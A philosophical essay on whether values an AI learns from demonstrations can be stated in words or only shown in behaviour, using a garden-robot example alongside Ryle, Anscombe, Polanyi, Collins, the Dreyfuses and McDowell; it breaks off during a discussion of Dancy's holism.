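# Whether Values Learned from Demonstrations Can Be Stated or Only Shown in Behaviour

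## What it means to state a value that was learned from examples

Learning from demonstration means acquiring a skill or a standard of conduct by watching what others do, without being given a rule. Apprentices learn much of their trade this way, and engineers use it to train robots and language models. Whether the learned standard can be put into words or a formula, or can only be shown by letting the learner act, depends heavily on what "stating a value" means.

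A delivery robot watches a gardener carry pots from the gate to the shed. Two paths lead there. The left path is 40 metres long and has no flowers. The right path is 60 metres long and crosses a flower bed, where each walk crushes about ten flowers. The gardener goes left every time. Nobody has told the robot whether the distance, the flowers, or both matter.

Each recorded trip is a *demonstration*, a record of what someone did in a situation, given to a learner as an example to follow. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use the word only for records that pair each situation with the action the expert took, such as "at the fork" with "left". Real records contain much more, including the time of day and the gardener's hat. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues point out in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) that much of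 this has no bearing on the task. The learner has to work out which parts of the expert's behaviour to imitate, with nothing in the record to show that the flowers are relevant and the hat is not.

### A way of acting and a way of scoring

A *policy* maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. *Imitation learning* means training a policy to act as the demonstrator did. The simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation with as few errors as possible. A robot trained this way might learn to go left at a particular fork.

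A *reward function* is a mapping that gives a number to each situation, action or outcome, higher meaning better. Researchers often write it as a weighted sum of features, a form that Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use throughout. Two features are enough for the garden:

$$R = -a \times (\text{metres walked}) - b \times (\text{flowers crushed})$$

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour a good choice. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts from a reward and learns how to act. In the garden, the left path scores $-40a$ and the right path $-60a - 10b$, so the left path scores higher whenever $20a + 10b$ is above zero. A gardener who cares only about distance ($a=1$, $b=0$), one who cares only about flowers ($a=0$, $b=1$), and one who would walk up to five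 metres to spare a flower ($a=1$, $b=5$) would all go left. Many reward functions can therefore explain the same choice, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000).

Cloning gives the robot a way of acting, while IRL gives it a way to score outcomes, from which it must still work out what to do. In a second garden, the short path is 30 metres long and crosses four flowers, while a detour around the flowers is 45 metres long. With $a=1$ and $b=5$, the short path scores $-50$ and the detour $-45$, so the robot using IRL takes the detour. With $b=0$, it takes the short path through the flowers. The cloned rule "At this fork, go left" gives no guidance here, because this is a different fork. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes the simplest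 version of a cloned policy, which copies the expert in every situation the expert visited and picks at random everywhere else. In a new environment, such a policy can behave quite meaninglessly.

This is roughly why Ng and Russell preferred rewards. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018). It is succinct because the formula above has only two weights, while a table of turns for a town with 500 forks has 500 entries. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with observing that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward stays the same or only needs extending to the new situations. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to cross a city quickly. A cloner learns to turn right at a particular intersection,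 while an IRL learner may learn to prefer roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which still helps at intersections the expert never saw. Transfer is also needed when engineers record drivers on a closed test track but want a car for city streets, an example from *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026).

The two weights are succinct, but they don't determine a path without a map and a procedure for comparing routes. And if many rewards fit the demonstrations, it is unclear whether the inferred one will transfer, a worry that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour raise in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

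Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested that worry in small simulated worlds with 20 situations and five actions. They gave each method 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert, then tried it in 1,000 new worlds where the same actions led to different places. They measured the loss, by the expert's true reward, in the worst of those worlds. With all demonstrations from a single world, cloning lost 15.05 and IRL lost 18.18, so the inferred reward transferred slightly worse than the copied policy. With demonstrations from ten worlds in turn, IRL's loss fell to 3.15, but an imitation method that also drew on varied worlds got down to 4.91, so most of the improvement came from the variety. In a second collection of worlds, which differed from one another less evenly, taking them in turn brought IRL only to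 19.59, against 20.01 for single-world cloning. IRL reached 12.63 there when the algorithm chose the worlds in which to watch the expert. These are toy worlds with rewards of a convenient form. Still, Ng and Russell's claim seems to hold for a reward inferred from sufficiently varied demonstrations, which a gardener who always faces the same fork doesn't provide.

### Values and habits

A *value* is a lasting tendency to rank outcomes or acts, and it carries over to new cases, unlike a habit, which is tied to the old ones. Suppose a builder reroutes the left of two paths so that it is now longer than the right and runs through the flowers. A gardener who still goes left has a habit, while one who switches to the right, and chooses paths on the same basis in a neighbour's garden, has a value.

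The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defines a person's value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. People can therefore value things they have never thought about. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had the chance to show this by running away from one.

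Whether a learner has acquired a value or only a habit depends on how it behaves when the cases change, not on whether it has a reward function or a policy. A cloned policy that takes camera images as input may have learned to respond to the flowers and may steer round them in every garden. A robot that does this has a value in the sense just given, even though it stores no reward function. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say one advantage of imitation learning is that a trained model can handle unseen situations that share structure with the demonstrated ones. Conversely, a reward of one point for stepping on a certain flagstone of the left path would reproduce all the gardener's trips but would not carry over to other cases.

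Even then, behaviour depends on beliefs as well as values. De Font-Reaulx imagines Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Similarly, the gardener may care only about distance but be wrong about which path is shorter.

A ranking also leaves out why one thing ranks above another. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. A bare list of scores can record that she ranks both being vaccinated and being free of flu highly, but not that she wants the first for the sake of the second. Similarly, if the gardener spares the flowers only because a neighbour complains, the scores look the same as those of someone who loves flowers, and differ only once the neighbour moves away.

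### Three senses of "stated"

Suppose the robot has learned to treat one crushed flower as equal to five metres of walking. People who ask whether this value can be stated may mean different things.

People who ask for a statement of a learned value may want any of three things. An *observer's statement* is a description of the value written by someone who studies the behaviour or the mechanism. For example, an engineer sends the robot through a hundred test gardens and writes that it accepts up to five extra metres to spare a flower. A *self-report* is a description given by the learner itself, which the robot could provide if it had a language module. A *usable statement* is a description that lets someone who never saw the demonstrations reach the same verdicts in new cases. For example, a courier who has never met the gardener could read it and pick the paths that the robot would pick.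 An observer's statement or a self-report may or may not be usable, since usability doesn't depend on who wrote the description.

One of these can easily hold without the others. Suppose the language module learned to talk from delivery manuals and answers, "I take the shortest route". The self-report is then wrong, although the engineer's statement is right. If the module instead answers, "I go where the gardener would go", that may well be true, but the courier can't use it to choose a path. An engineer who examines the network may find a group of units that respond to petals and lower the score of a path. This is a correct observer's statement about the mechanism, but the courier still can't use it to choose a path, because it doesn't specify how much extra distance avoiding petals is worth. If the robot has no language module, there is no self-report, but the engineer's sentence about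 five metres is as good as before. Human learners can be in a similar position when they have *tacit knowledge*, which they use but cannot, or do not, put into words.

A stated value could also be either the gardener's or the robot's. If the gardener explained that the flowers matter, we would know what the gardener cares about, but not what the robot learned. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents an algorithm that finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Gammelli and colleagues explain how this is possible. If the robot's average metres walked and flowers crushed match the gardener's, its score matches the gardener's under *any* weights $a$ and $b$, so the algorithm can work without the right ones. An engineer who printed out the robot's weights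 could therefore find numbers that the gardener would reject, even though the robot performs about as well as the gardener in that garden.

### What a statement has to pass

A statement of the robot's value should pass four tests. It must match what the robot does in the recorded cases. It must also cover new cases. A reader must be able to apply it without already sharing the value it is supposed to convey. Finally, it must be short enough for a person to read and check.

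| Candidate statement | Agrees with the record | Covers new cases | Needs no hidden judgement | Manageable length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A log of every trip so far | yes | no | yes | no |
| "Take the shorter path" | yes | no, wrong in the second garden | yes | yes |
| "Take the path a considerate person would take" | depends on the reader | depends on the reader | no | yes |
| A print-out of the network's weights | yes | yes | yes | no |
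| "Walk up to five extra metres to spare a flower" | yes | yes, where only distance and flowers matter | nearly | yes |

The print-out is the instructive entry. Anyone who works through the arithmetic gets exactly the robot's action, in old gardens and new ones, with no judgement required. But the list may run to millions of numbers, and nobody learns from reading it whether the robot cares about flowers. Without a limit on length, every value that a computer has learned would count as stated the moment someone copied the file, and the question would be empty for machines. (For people it would remain open, since nobody can print out a gardener.)

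Counting the forks at which the statement and the robot agree can miss an important difference. A summary that is right at 99 forks out of 100 could still send the courier through the prize roses. When comparing two policies, Arora and Doshi warn, a difference in a single situation can be decisive if the right action there is crucial to the task. They prefer to measure how much value is lost, but that requires knowing the true reward.

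The "nearly" in the last row covers harder cases, such as whether a dandelion or a fallen petal counts as a flower. Readers can settle these by good sense, but then the statement depends on judgement again. The engineer can instead add clauses, which makes the statement longer. How far this goes for real values is central to the dispute over whether morality is *codifiable*, meaning that it can be written as a finite set of general rules that give the right verdicts without further judgement. People who think a few extra clauses are enough will expect good statements of most values, while people who think the clauses never run out will expect every short statement to rely on readers who already half know what it means.

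Several kinds of evidence are relevant to different senses of "stated". Philosophers argue about whether any set of rules could fully capture practical knowledge or morality. Psychologists test self-reports by comparing what experts and people making moral judgments say with what they do. Mathematicians prove when a reward is *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data would determine it uniquely. These proofs establish limits on what an observer can infer from behaviour, but have little to do with whether a learner can describe itself. Training experiments show what a learner carries over to new cases, for instance after *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Analysts try to extract from behaviour either formal rules or a *constitution*, a written set of principles meant to describe or guide a system's choices. Researchers can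 also ask a language model directly what its values are, then check its answer against its choices.

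## Philosophical arguments about practical knowledge

Philosophers distinguish knowing how to do something, such as swim or comfort a friend, from knowing that something is true, for example that Turin is in Italy. People who learn values by watching others seem mainly to learn how to act. Some philosophers hold that all knowing how consists in knowing truths. If so, these people know something that might be possible to state in a sentence. Gilbert Ryle argued against this view in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). Many of his examples concern cooks and chess players, but he also treated good behaviour as something people know how to do. Dougherty argues in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* that ethical concerns lay behind Ryle's interest in the subject.

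### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued against opponents he called intellectualists. They held that to do something intelligently, an agent first considers a suitable rule and then carries it out. A chef, for example, would silently recite the recipe and then cook.

1. Suppose an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable rule, and does so intelligently.
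2. People consider rules well or badly. A man about to rescue a swimmer might call to mind a cooking recipe, which would be silly.
3. Considering the right rule is therefore an intelligent act, so by step 1 the agent must first consider a rule for choosing rules.
4. People can choose that rule well or badly too, so they need yet another rule, and so on without end.

If step 1 were true, nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. People do, so step 1 is false.

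An agent that has the right rule in mind must still apply it. Rules are general and can't describe every detail of a situation, so applying one takes good sense. A second rule about how to apply the first would itself have to be applied. (Wittgenstein raised a similar worry about rules, which John McDowell later extended to morality.) Ryle borrowed an illustration from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise: "If these premises are true, the conclusion is true." The pupil accepts it, recites it and still doesn't see. The teacher could add premises forever without helping, because the pupil lacks the ability to move from premises to conclusion, and no premise can supply it.

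Ryle makes the same point about advice with a chess example. A strong player tells a weak one every rule and tactic he can think of. The weak player memorises them all and still plays badly, because he doesn't recall the right tactic when he needs it, or recalls it and can't see how to use it.

Ryle says it is always possible in principle to state the reasons for a skilled person's success, and he cites Aristotle on reasoning, Izaak Walton on fishing and Mrs Beeton on cooking as people who extracted principles from practice. He thought such principles helped beginners, and called them "banisters for toddlers". Yet a few pages later he writes that experts cannot tell us what they know and can only show it. The two remarks are consistent if "telling" means passing on the skill. Mrs Beeton can describe what good cooks do, but someone who has memorised her book may still cook badly.

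Ryle's argument is therefore compatible with an observer's statement of the value. It rules out only a statement that a reader could use without any judgement. The courier who reads "Walk up to five extra metres to spare a flower" needs to be able to measure a path and recognise a flower, but most couriers can do both. The regress shows that a reader must already have some practical ability, but not that the reader must already have the particular value the sentence describes.

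A learner's inability to state what it has learned isn't evidence that nobody can state it. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle imagines a boy who learns chess without ever hearing or reading the rules. He watches other people's moves and notices which of his own they accept. He ends up playing correctly and protesting when an opponent cheats, but he can't state a single rule, even though the rules of chess fit on a page. The boy also learns from having his illegal moves rejected, whereas a policy trained purely by behavioural cloning learns only from the moves of others.

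Values may be harder to write down than the rules of chess. Ryle observes that some traits show themselves in an unlimited variety of ways. To convey the particular pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to show her actions, words, thoughts and feelings in a great many situations. No sentence of the form "whenever this happens, she does that" would have been enough. If kindness and fairness are like this, every short rule for them will leave something out. But Ryle is making an observation about character, and he doesn't prove that no shorter description could work. Austen's novel is also a written text, and readers learn from its examples to predict how the heroine would behave in a new scene, much as a robot learns from a gardener's demonstrations.

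### The intellectualist reply

Ryle's regress argument depends on the premise that people have to consider a piece of knowledge in order to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* cites Carl Ginet's objection that a person leaving a room uses her knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, yet formulates no thought about doors. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that only intentional acts require knowing how. A driver who brakes at a red light needn't intentionally contemplate the fact that the light is red, so there is no earlier act of contemplation that requires know-how. In 2011 Stanley argued that if using one's knowledge of facts is an action that requires know-how, then so is using one's know-how, and the regress applies to Ryle's own view as well.

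Brian Weatherson has since revived the regress argument by pointing out that unintentional performances can be intelligent, as when a driver remembers to check the blind spot. Bringing the right maxim to mind at the right moment could be such a performance. If doing so requires know-how, and know-how is knowledge of truths, the regress starts again. Stanley has answered that any such regress would also apply to Ryle's view, since using know-how would be as much an action as using knowledge of facts.

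Julia Tanney defends Ryle in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. Intellectualists introduced knowledge of truths to explain why some actions are intelligent. She argues that if the right truth simply gets triggered at the right time, their account leaves the success unexplained, and it is unclear why they needed the truth at all. This is a fair objection to intellectualism as an explanation. But the door example still seems right, and it defeats the original argument, because people do act on knowledge that they never put into words. The example doesn't show that such knowledge can be readily stated, since someone can know a truth and still struggle to express it.

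Stanley and Williamson also proposed an account of what the truth is. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes their definition, which comes to this when simplified:

> Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if, for some way *w*, she knows under a practical mode of presentation that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle.

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. You might think of the same woman in two ways, as your neighbour and as the mayor, without realising that they are one person. A practical mode is supposed to be the way people think of an action when they know how to do it.

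One argument for this account is linguistic. Someone who knows where to find an Italian newspaper knows a true answer to the question "Where can I find one?" By analogy, someone who knows how to swim knows a true answer to "How could I swim?" Critics reply that this argument relies too heavily on English. French speakers say *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a verb for knowing how to do things that never takes a question or a "that" clause.

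The practical mode is meant to answer a counterexample. A swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells you, "That is a way in which you could swim too." You believe her and she is right, so you now know a true answer to the question of how you could swim, but you might still drown if someone threw you into the pool. Stanley and Williamson reply that you know this truth by observation but not practically. Stanley later suggested that you need to know how you could swim in your *present* physical state, rather than after training. But imagine Mary, a skilled swimmer who has forgotten how to swim and then watches a recording of herself from the day before. She learns how she can swim in her present state, and she would drown too. According to the encyclopedia, intellectualists can hardly do without practical modes. Critics such as John Koethe suspect that the practical mode is just know-how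 under another name, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it doesn't solve the problem.

Even if the intellectualists are right and practical knowledge is propositional, it might not be statable in a way that helps a reader who missed the demonstrations. Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, describes a proposition as the sort of thing that people can believe or assert, which suggests that someone could assert what Hannah knows. In an example from *Practical Modes of Presentation*, a speaker does so by pointing at a cyclist and saying that *that* way is a way for Hannah to ride. The sentence is true, but the word "that" gets its meaning from the cyclist, so someone who reads it the next day, with no cyclist in sight, learns nothing about riding. Also, in the 2001 account, the practical mode belongs to how Hannah thinks of the proposition, not to the proposition itself,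 so asserting the proposition leaves out what separates Hannah from someone who has merely watched.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carlotta Pavese has tried to make practical modes less mysterious by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a system can perform and specifies how to combine them. Likewise, to think of a task practically is to represent it through instructions that one can carry out. Since a program is a text, this brings practical knowledge much closer to something that can be written down. However, a reader can follow the instructions only if they can perform the operations. The robot and the courier can both follow "Measure both paths, count the flowers, add five metres for each flower", because both can measure and count, but only the robot can follow "Raise the output of unit 4,012". Other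 critics doubt that the comparison covers everything. Neil Levy argues that skilled movement depends on representations in the motor system that don't consist of concepts.

### The shopping list and the detective

Ryle and his critics were concerned with skills, whereas Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is about what people are doing and why, which they can usually put into words. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down at a pump, filling a house's water tank with poisoned water that will kill the people inside. If asked why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping, and if asked why he is pumping, he can answer that he wants to poison them. Anscombe held that an act is intentional when this question "Why?", which asks for a reason for acting, applies to it. The question doesn't apply if the person can honestly reply, "I didn't know I was doing that."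 For example, if a man knows that he is sawing a plank but doesn't know that it belongs to Smith, he is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

In Anscombe's example, a man pumping water knows what he is doing without observation, which she called practical knowledge. A bystander has to watch his arm to work it out. Practical knowledge lets the agent say something definite about his action, but only a limited amount. If a courier asks a gardener why she went left, "To spare the flowers" is a good answer, but it doesn't tell the courier how far she would walk to spare them.

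To explain how practical knowledge differs from observation, Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The list and the detective's record may end up with exactly the same words. But if the man has "butter" on his list and buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct it. The man's knowledge of his own intentional action resembles the list rather than the detective's record.

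Anscombe didn't apply this test to rules inferred by machines, but by her criterion an inferred reward function resembles the detective's record. If the gardener goes right one morning for no reason that the formula covers, the engineer has to revise the formula, because the gardener never undertook to follow it. The same goes for the engineer's sentence about how far the robot will walk to spare a flower. However, the formula's role changes once the engineer installs it as the robot's objective. If the robot then tramples a rose that it could have spared by walking two extra metres, the engineer will repair the robot and leave the formula alone. The formula's text is identical in both roles, so no one could tell from the text alone which role it has.

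The extension gets more complicated when the demonstrator makes mistakes. If engineers dismiss the gardener's one odd trip in a hundred as a mistake and keep the formula, they are treating the formula as a list that she failed to follow, which needs some support beyond the trips themselves. Similarly, the detective can see the margarine, but not whether the man misread his list or changed his mind about the butter.

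The test also applies to self-reports. Suppose the robot's language module outputs "I avoid flowers", and the robot then walks over some. If the robot corrects its path to fit the sentence, the sentence worked as a shopping list. If it changes the sentence to fit its path, the sentence was a record, like the detective's. Such a record could be very accurate, but it wouldn't be practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense, and an engineer watching the robot might produce one just as accurate.

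### Tacit knowledge, and how much of it can become explicit

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His main example was that people can pick out a familiar face from a million others but usually can't say how. Polanyi noted that the police helped witnesses communicate more by letting them choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. A witness can convey a good deal this way that she couldn't have described, but she still can't say how she matches the pictures to her memory.

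Polanyi argued that people can recognise a face without being able to say how because they rely on its features while attending to the whole. He thought moral teaching worked similarly. Once people have made a teaching their own, they stop attending to it and use it to judge other things. If so, people may be least able to describe the values they hold most deeply, although someone who watches them judge might be able to.

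His earlier book, *Personal Knowledge* (1958), contains a case in which an observer manages it completely. Cyclists stay upright by steering towards the side on which they are falling. For a given angle of tilt, the curvature of the turn they need depends on their speed $v$:

$$\text{curvature} \propto \frac{1}{v^2}$$

To stay balanced, a cyclist going twice as fast needs a turn only a quarter as sharp. Ordinary cyclists conform to this rule without having heard of it. The rule is a short, true and general description of what they do, and an engineer could use it to build a bicycle that balances itself. It fails only for human beginners, who will still fall off after memorising it because they can't do the calculation while they are falling.

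The sociologist Harry Collins took that last point further in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), which sorts tacit knowledge by what keeps it from becoming explicit. People could describe *relational* tacit knowledge but don't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or assume everyone has it. The gardener may not mention that her neighbour complains about crushed flowers, since everyone in the village knows. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body and the brain. Collins's example is cycling, and he argued that cyclists can't steer by a written rule because they would have to apply it too quickly. On an asteroid with hardly any gravity, a cyclist would fall so slowly that she could look up the rule and follow it. Scientists can in principle write down somatic knowledge even if the person who has it never could.

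*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires a sense of when to give way and what a driver's glance means, and these conventions differ between cities and change over time. Collins argued that people acquire this knowledge by taking part in the society, and that nobody knows how to make it explicit or can foresee how anyone might.

In 1985 the Japanese company Matsushita wanted to build a home bread-making machine, but its engineers couldn't get the kneading right. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. After imitating him for a while, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The engineers needed another year to build a prototype that could do the same. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made this a standard example of tacit knowledge becoming explicit. Tanaka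 had watched and copied an expert, then put into words something he hadn't told her. Rodrigo Ribeiro and Collins objected that the machine only reproduces a movement, while the people who use it still supply much of the judgement that a baker would.

Collins's division suggests that some values are easier to state than others. A fixed exchange rate between metres and flowers would be somatic at most, and the engineer's sentence captures it. Being considerate or polite looks more like riding in traffic. Whether it is considerate to cut through a neighbour's garden depends on conventions that neighbours are always renegotiating, so a written rule might be correct at first and wrong a few years later. Still, Collins's claim that nobody can foresee how to make such knowledge explicit describes what people can currently imagine and does not prove that it is impossible. Language was one of his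 examples of collective knowledge, and language models now follow its conventions well after training mostly on text. This counts against the idea that only a participant in social life can acquire such knowledge, but it does not show that the knowledge can be made explicit, because a model's weights are no easier to read than a brain.

### Whether experts can explain themselves

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, thought that experts stop using rules. *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes five stages in learning a skill: novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise. A novice driver follows a rule such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, whose sounds are hard to capture in a rule. A competent driver picks a goal and plans around it. A proficient driver sees at once what matters in a situation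 but still has to decide what to do, while an expert acts without having to decide. On this account, responses built up from many particular situations replace the rules, rather than the rules becoming unconscious.

The brothers supported this with an informal experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played a slightly weaker master at about five seconds a move while adding numbers read to him at about one per second. He more than held his own. This is good evidence that Kaplan didn't need to reason consciously through his moves, so it fits Ryle's view too, but it isn't evidence that a programmer couldn't have written a rule that picks the same moves.

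The Dreyfuses also claimed that an expert asked for her rules regresses to the level of a beginner and recites rules she no longer uses. They extended the account to ethics in *What Is Morality?* (1990). In their account, a child learns never to lie, then learns some exceptions, and as an adult tells the truth or lies as the situation requires, without consulting any rule. The extension is weaker than the original because ethics has no record comparable to Kaplan's results to show which of two people is the expert when they disagree about a lie.

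Julia Annas, who also thinks of virtue as a kind of skill, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about explanation. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), she argued that a real skill includes the ability to explain what one is doing. An apprentice electrician has to find out why the wires go where they do. One who merely copies her teacher's movements doesn't acquire the skill and will be lost when the next house has a different layout. Annas agreed with the Dreyfuses that experts often act without deliberating. A pianist doesn't think about each note, but her understanding of the piece still shapes how she plays it, and she can talk about it if asked.

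Some of this disagreement is about words. Faced with an inarticulate master, such as a worker who sorts day-old chicks by sex at great speed, Annas can say that the worker has a knack and not a skill. No inarticulate expert could then be a counterexample to her view. Her claim about *learning* is harder to defend in this way and more interesting, since it implies that learners need reasons to cope with new situations and to improve. Ryle would have accepted only part of it. He thought that a person might know how to behave and yet give poor advice, because advising also requires the abilities to abstract, to express and to impress. But he also distinguished training, such as teaching a soldier to read maps, from the drill given to a circus seal, and thought that training, unlike drill, enables people to notice and correct their own mistakes.

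Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, draws on Polanyi and the Dreyfuses to argue that imitation learning misses what experts value. In her model, an expert interprets a situation through conflicts between commitments, such as efficiency and craftsmanship. Over time these conflicts settle into stable priorities, which produce the expert's actions. Two experts can therefore act alike for different reasons, so their reasons can't be reconstructed from behaviour alone. Yuan's argument is conceptual, and it goes further than Polanyi and the Dreyfuses, who said that experts can't fully tell us what they know. She claims that their behaviour doesn't fully show it either. Someone could accept the earlier claim and reject Yuan's, as Ryle probably would have, since he thought that skilled action displays skill. If two experts' priorities ever lead to different actions, a demonstration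 in the right situation would reveal the difference, so Yuan's conclusion is safe only for experts whose priorities always lead to the same actions.

The accounts lead to different expectations about a machine that learns only from examples, although most of these philosophers didn't have such a learner in mind. On the Dreyfuses' account, enough varied examples, together with experience of how its own choices turn out, should produce good judgement in new cases. Any short rule that an analyst extracts should do noticeably worse than the learner, and if the learner can talk, it should tend to repeat textbook rules that don't match what it does. Annas's account suggests that the learner will do well in familiar cases and badly in those where the reason behind the demonstrated act no longer applies, and that giving it the reasons along with the examples should help. The Dreyfuses would be wrong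 about a particular value if a short extracted rule matched the learner's behaviour in cases new to both the learner and the analyst. It would count against Annas's claim if learners given only examples handled new cases as well as learners given reasons too. Ryle's regress gives no prediction, because it concerns what a reader must be able to do before any rule is useful.

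## Philosophical arguments about whether morality can be written as rules

Aristotle doubted that anyone could say in general terms how to act well. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he warns readers not to expect more exactness than the subject allows, and says that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part. For example, he thinks reasoning can't easily settle how angry someone may get before deserving blame, because that depends on the particular facts, and "judgment depends on perception" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, 2016).

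Aristotle makes a related point about law. Laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case, so a judge sometimes has to correct the law to fit the case. He compares this to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to follow the stone. He didn't reject every rule, since he also says that there is no right way to commit adultery, theft or murder. Philosophers now call views that deny that morality depends on general principles *particularism*, and the opposing views *generalism*. They still disagree about whether Aristotle was a particularist.

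### McDowell's argument from rule-following

John McDowell turned Aristotle's remarks into an argument that morality is uncodifiable. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, takes kindness as his example. Simplified, the argument goes like this:

1. A kind person reliably notices what kindness requires in each situation, and this is a sort of knowledge.
2. It is natural to assume that someone could state this knowledge, even if the kind person can't. The statement would be a general principle which, together with the facts of a case, entails what to do.
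3. But suppose you try to write down your own view of how people should behave. However careful you are, cases will turn up in which applying your rules mechanically strikes you as wrong, and not because you have changed your mind.
4. Someone may insist that there must be a principle anyway. Without one, nothing would make your judgements consistent from case to case.
5. Wittgenstein's discussion of rules undermines this reply. Even where there is a formula, the formula doesn't settle by itself what counts as going on in the same way.
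6. So the lack of a formula doesn't show that your judgements are inconsistent, and there is no reason to insist on a hidden principle.

Step 5 relies on a famous example in which a teacher trains a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and thinks he is going on as before. His answers up to 1000 fit both the rule the teacher meant and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that". More examples wouldn't help, because any finite number of them leaves the later steps open. Asking the pupil for his rule wouldn't help either, since he could sincerely have said, "I'm adding 2 each time," and he may apply those words differently from the teacher.

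The garden case illustrates the point about examples, since many reward functions fit every trip the gardener makes. The point about formulas, which is close to Ryle's regress, goes further because it still applies after an engineer has picked one of those functions.

McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that pupils won't write 1004, but that we misunderstand where this confidence comes from. We picture a mechanism in the pupil's mind that produces the right numbers. According to McDowell, we respond in the same way because we share a great deal, including a sense of what is similar to what. He takes this idea from Stanley Cavell, who was explaining what Wittgenstein meant by "forms of life".

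McDowell applies the same idea to moral teaching. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and can then handle new cases without further advice. McDowell thinks the better explanation is that, given our common human nature, the teaching changes which situations strike the pupil as alike. Supposing that the pupil has extracted a universal formula makes the learning harder to explain, he argues, because the pupil would have had to guess the right formula from very little evidence.

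That account seems right about what the pupil does, but it doesn't settle what an observer could write down. The same is true of Ryle's example of a boy who learns chess by watching others play.

The whole argument has a similar gap. There is a formula for adding 2, so Wittgenstein's example can't show that morality lacks one. At most, it shows that a formula is less of a safeguard than people imagine. Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever point out in the encyclopedia that this needn't trouble traditional moral theory, since Kantians could be content if Kant's supreme moral principle turned out to be no worse off than a basic rule of logic.

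The claim that morality is uncodifiable therefore depends on step 3, for which McDowell mostly appeals to what should seem plausible "to an unprejudiced eye". He gives some reasons elsewhere in the paper. Suppose an act will upset one person, but another person has a right to it. A kind person must be able to tell when the right matters more, so nobody can fully understand kindness without understanding fairness, and the same is true of the other virtues. A rule for kindness would then have to include rules for all of them. He also describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends explains what she did, but on another evening a different concern might properly have taken priority, and McDowell denies that anyone could rank such concerns in advance for every situation.

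These are good reasons to expect a code for kindness to be much longer than "Walk up to five extra metres to spare a flower", which was short because only two things mattered, but they don't show that the code would never end.

### Holism, and why it leaves room for principles

Jonathan Dancy argued for particularism from the nature of reasons. In *Moral Reasons* (1993) he imagines borrowing a book from a friend, then discovering that she stole it from the library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy thinks that in this case he has no reason at all to do so. On a more conventional view, he would still have some reason to return it to her, but a stronger reason to take it to the library.

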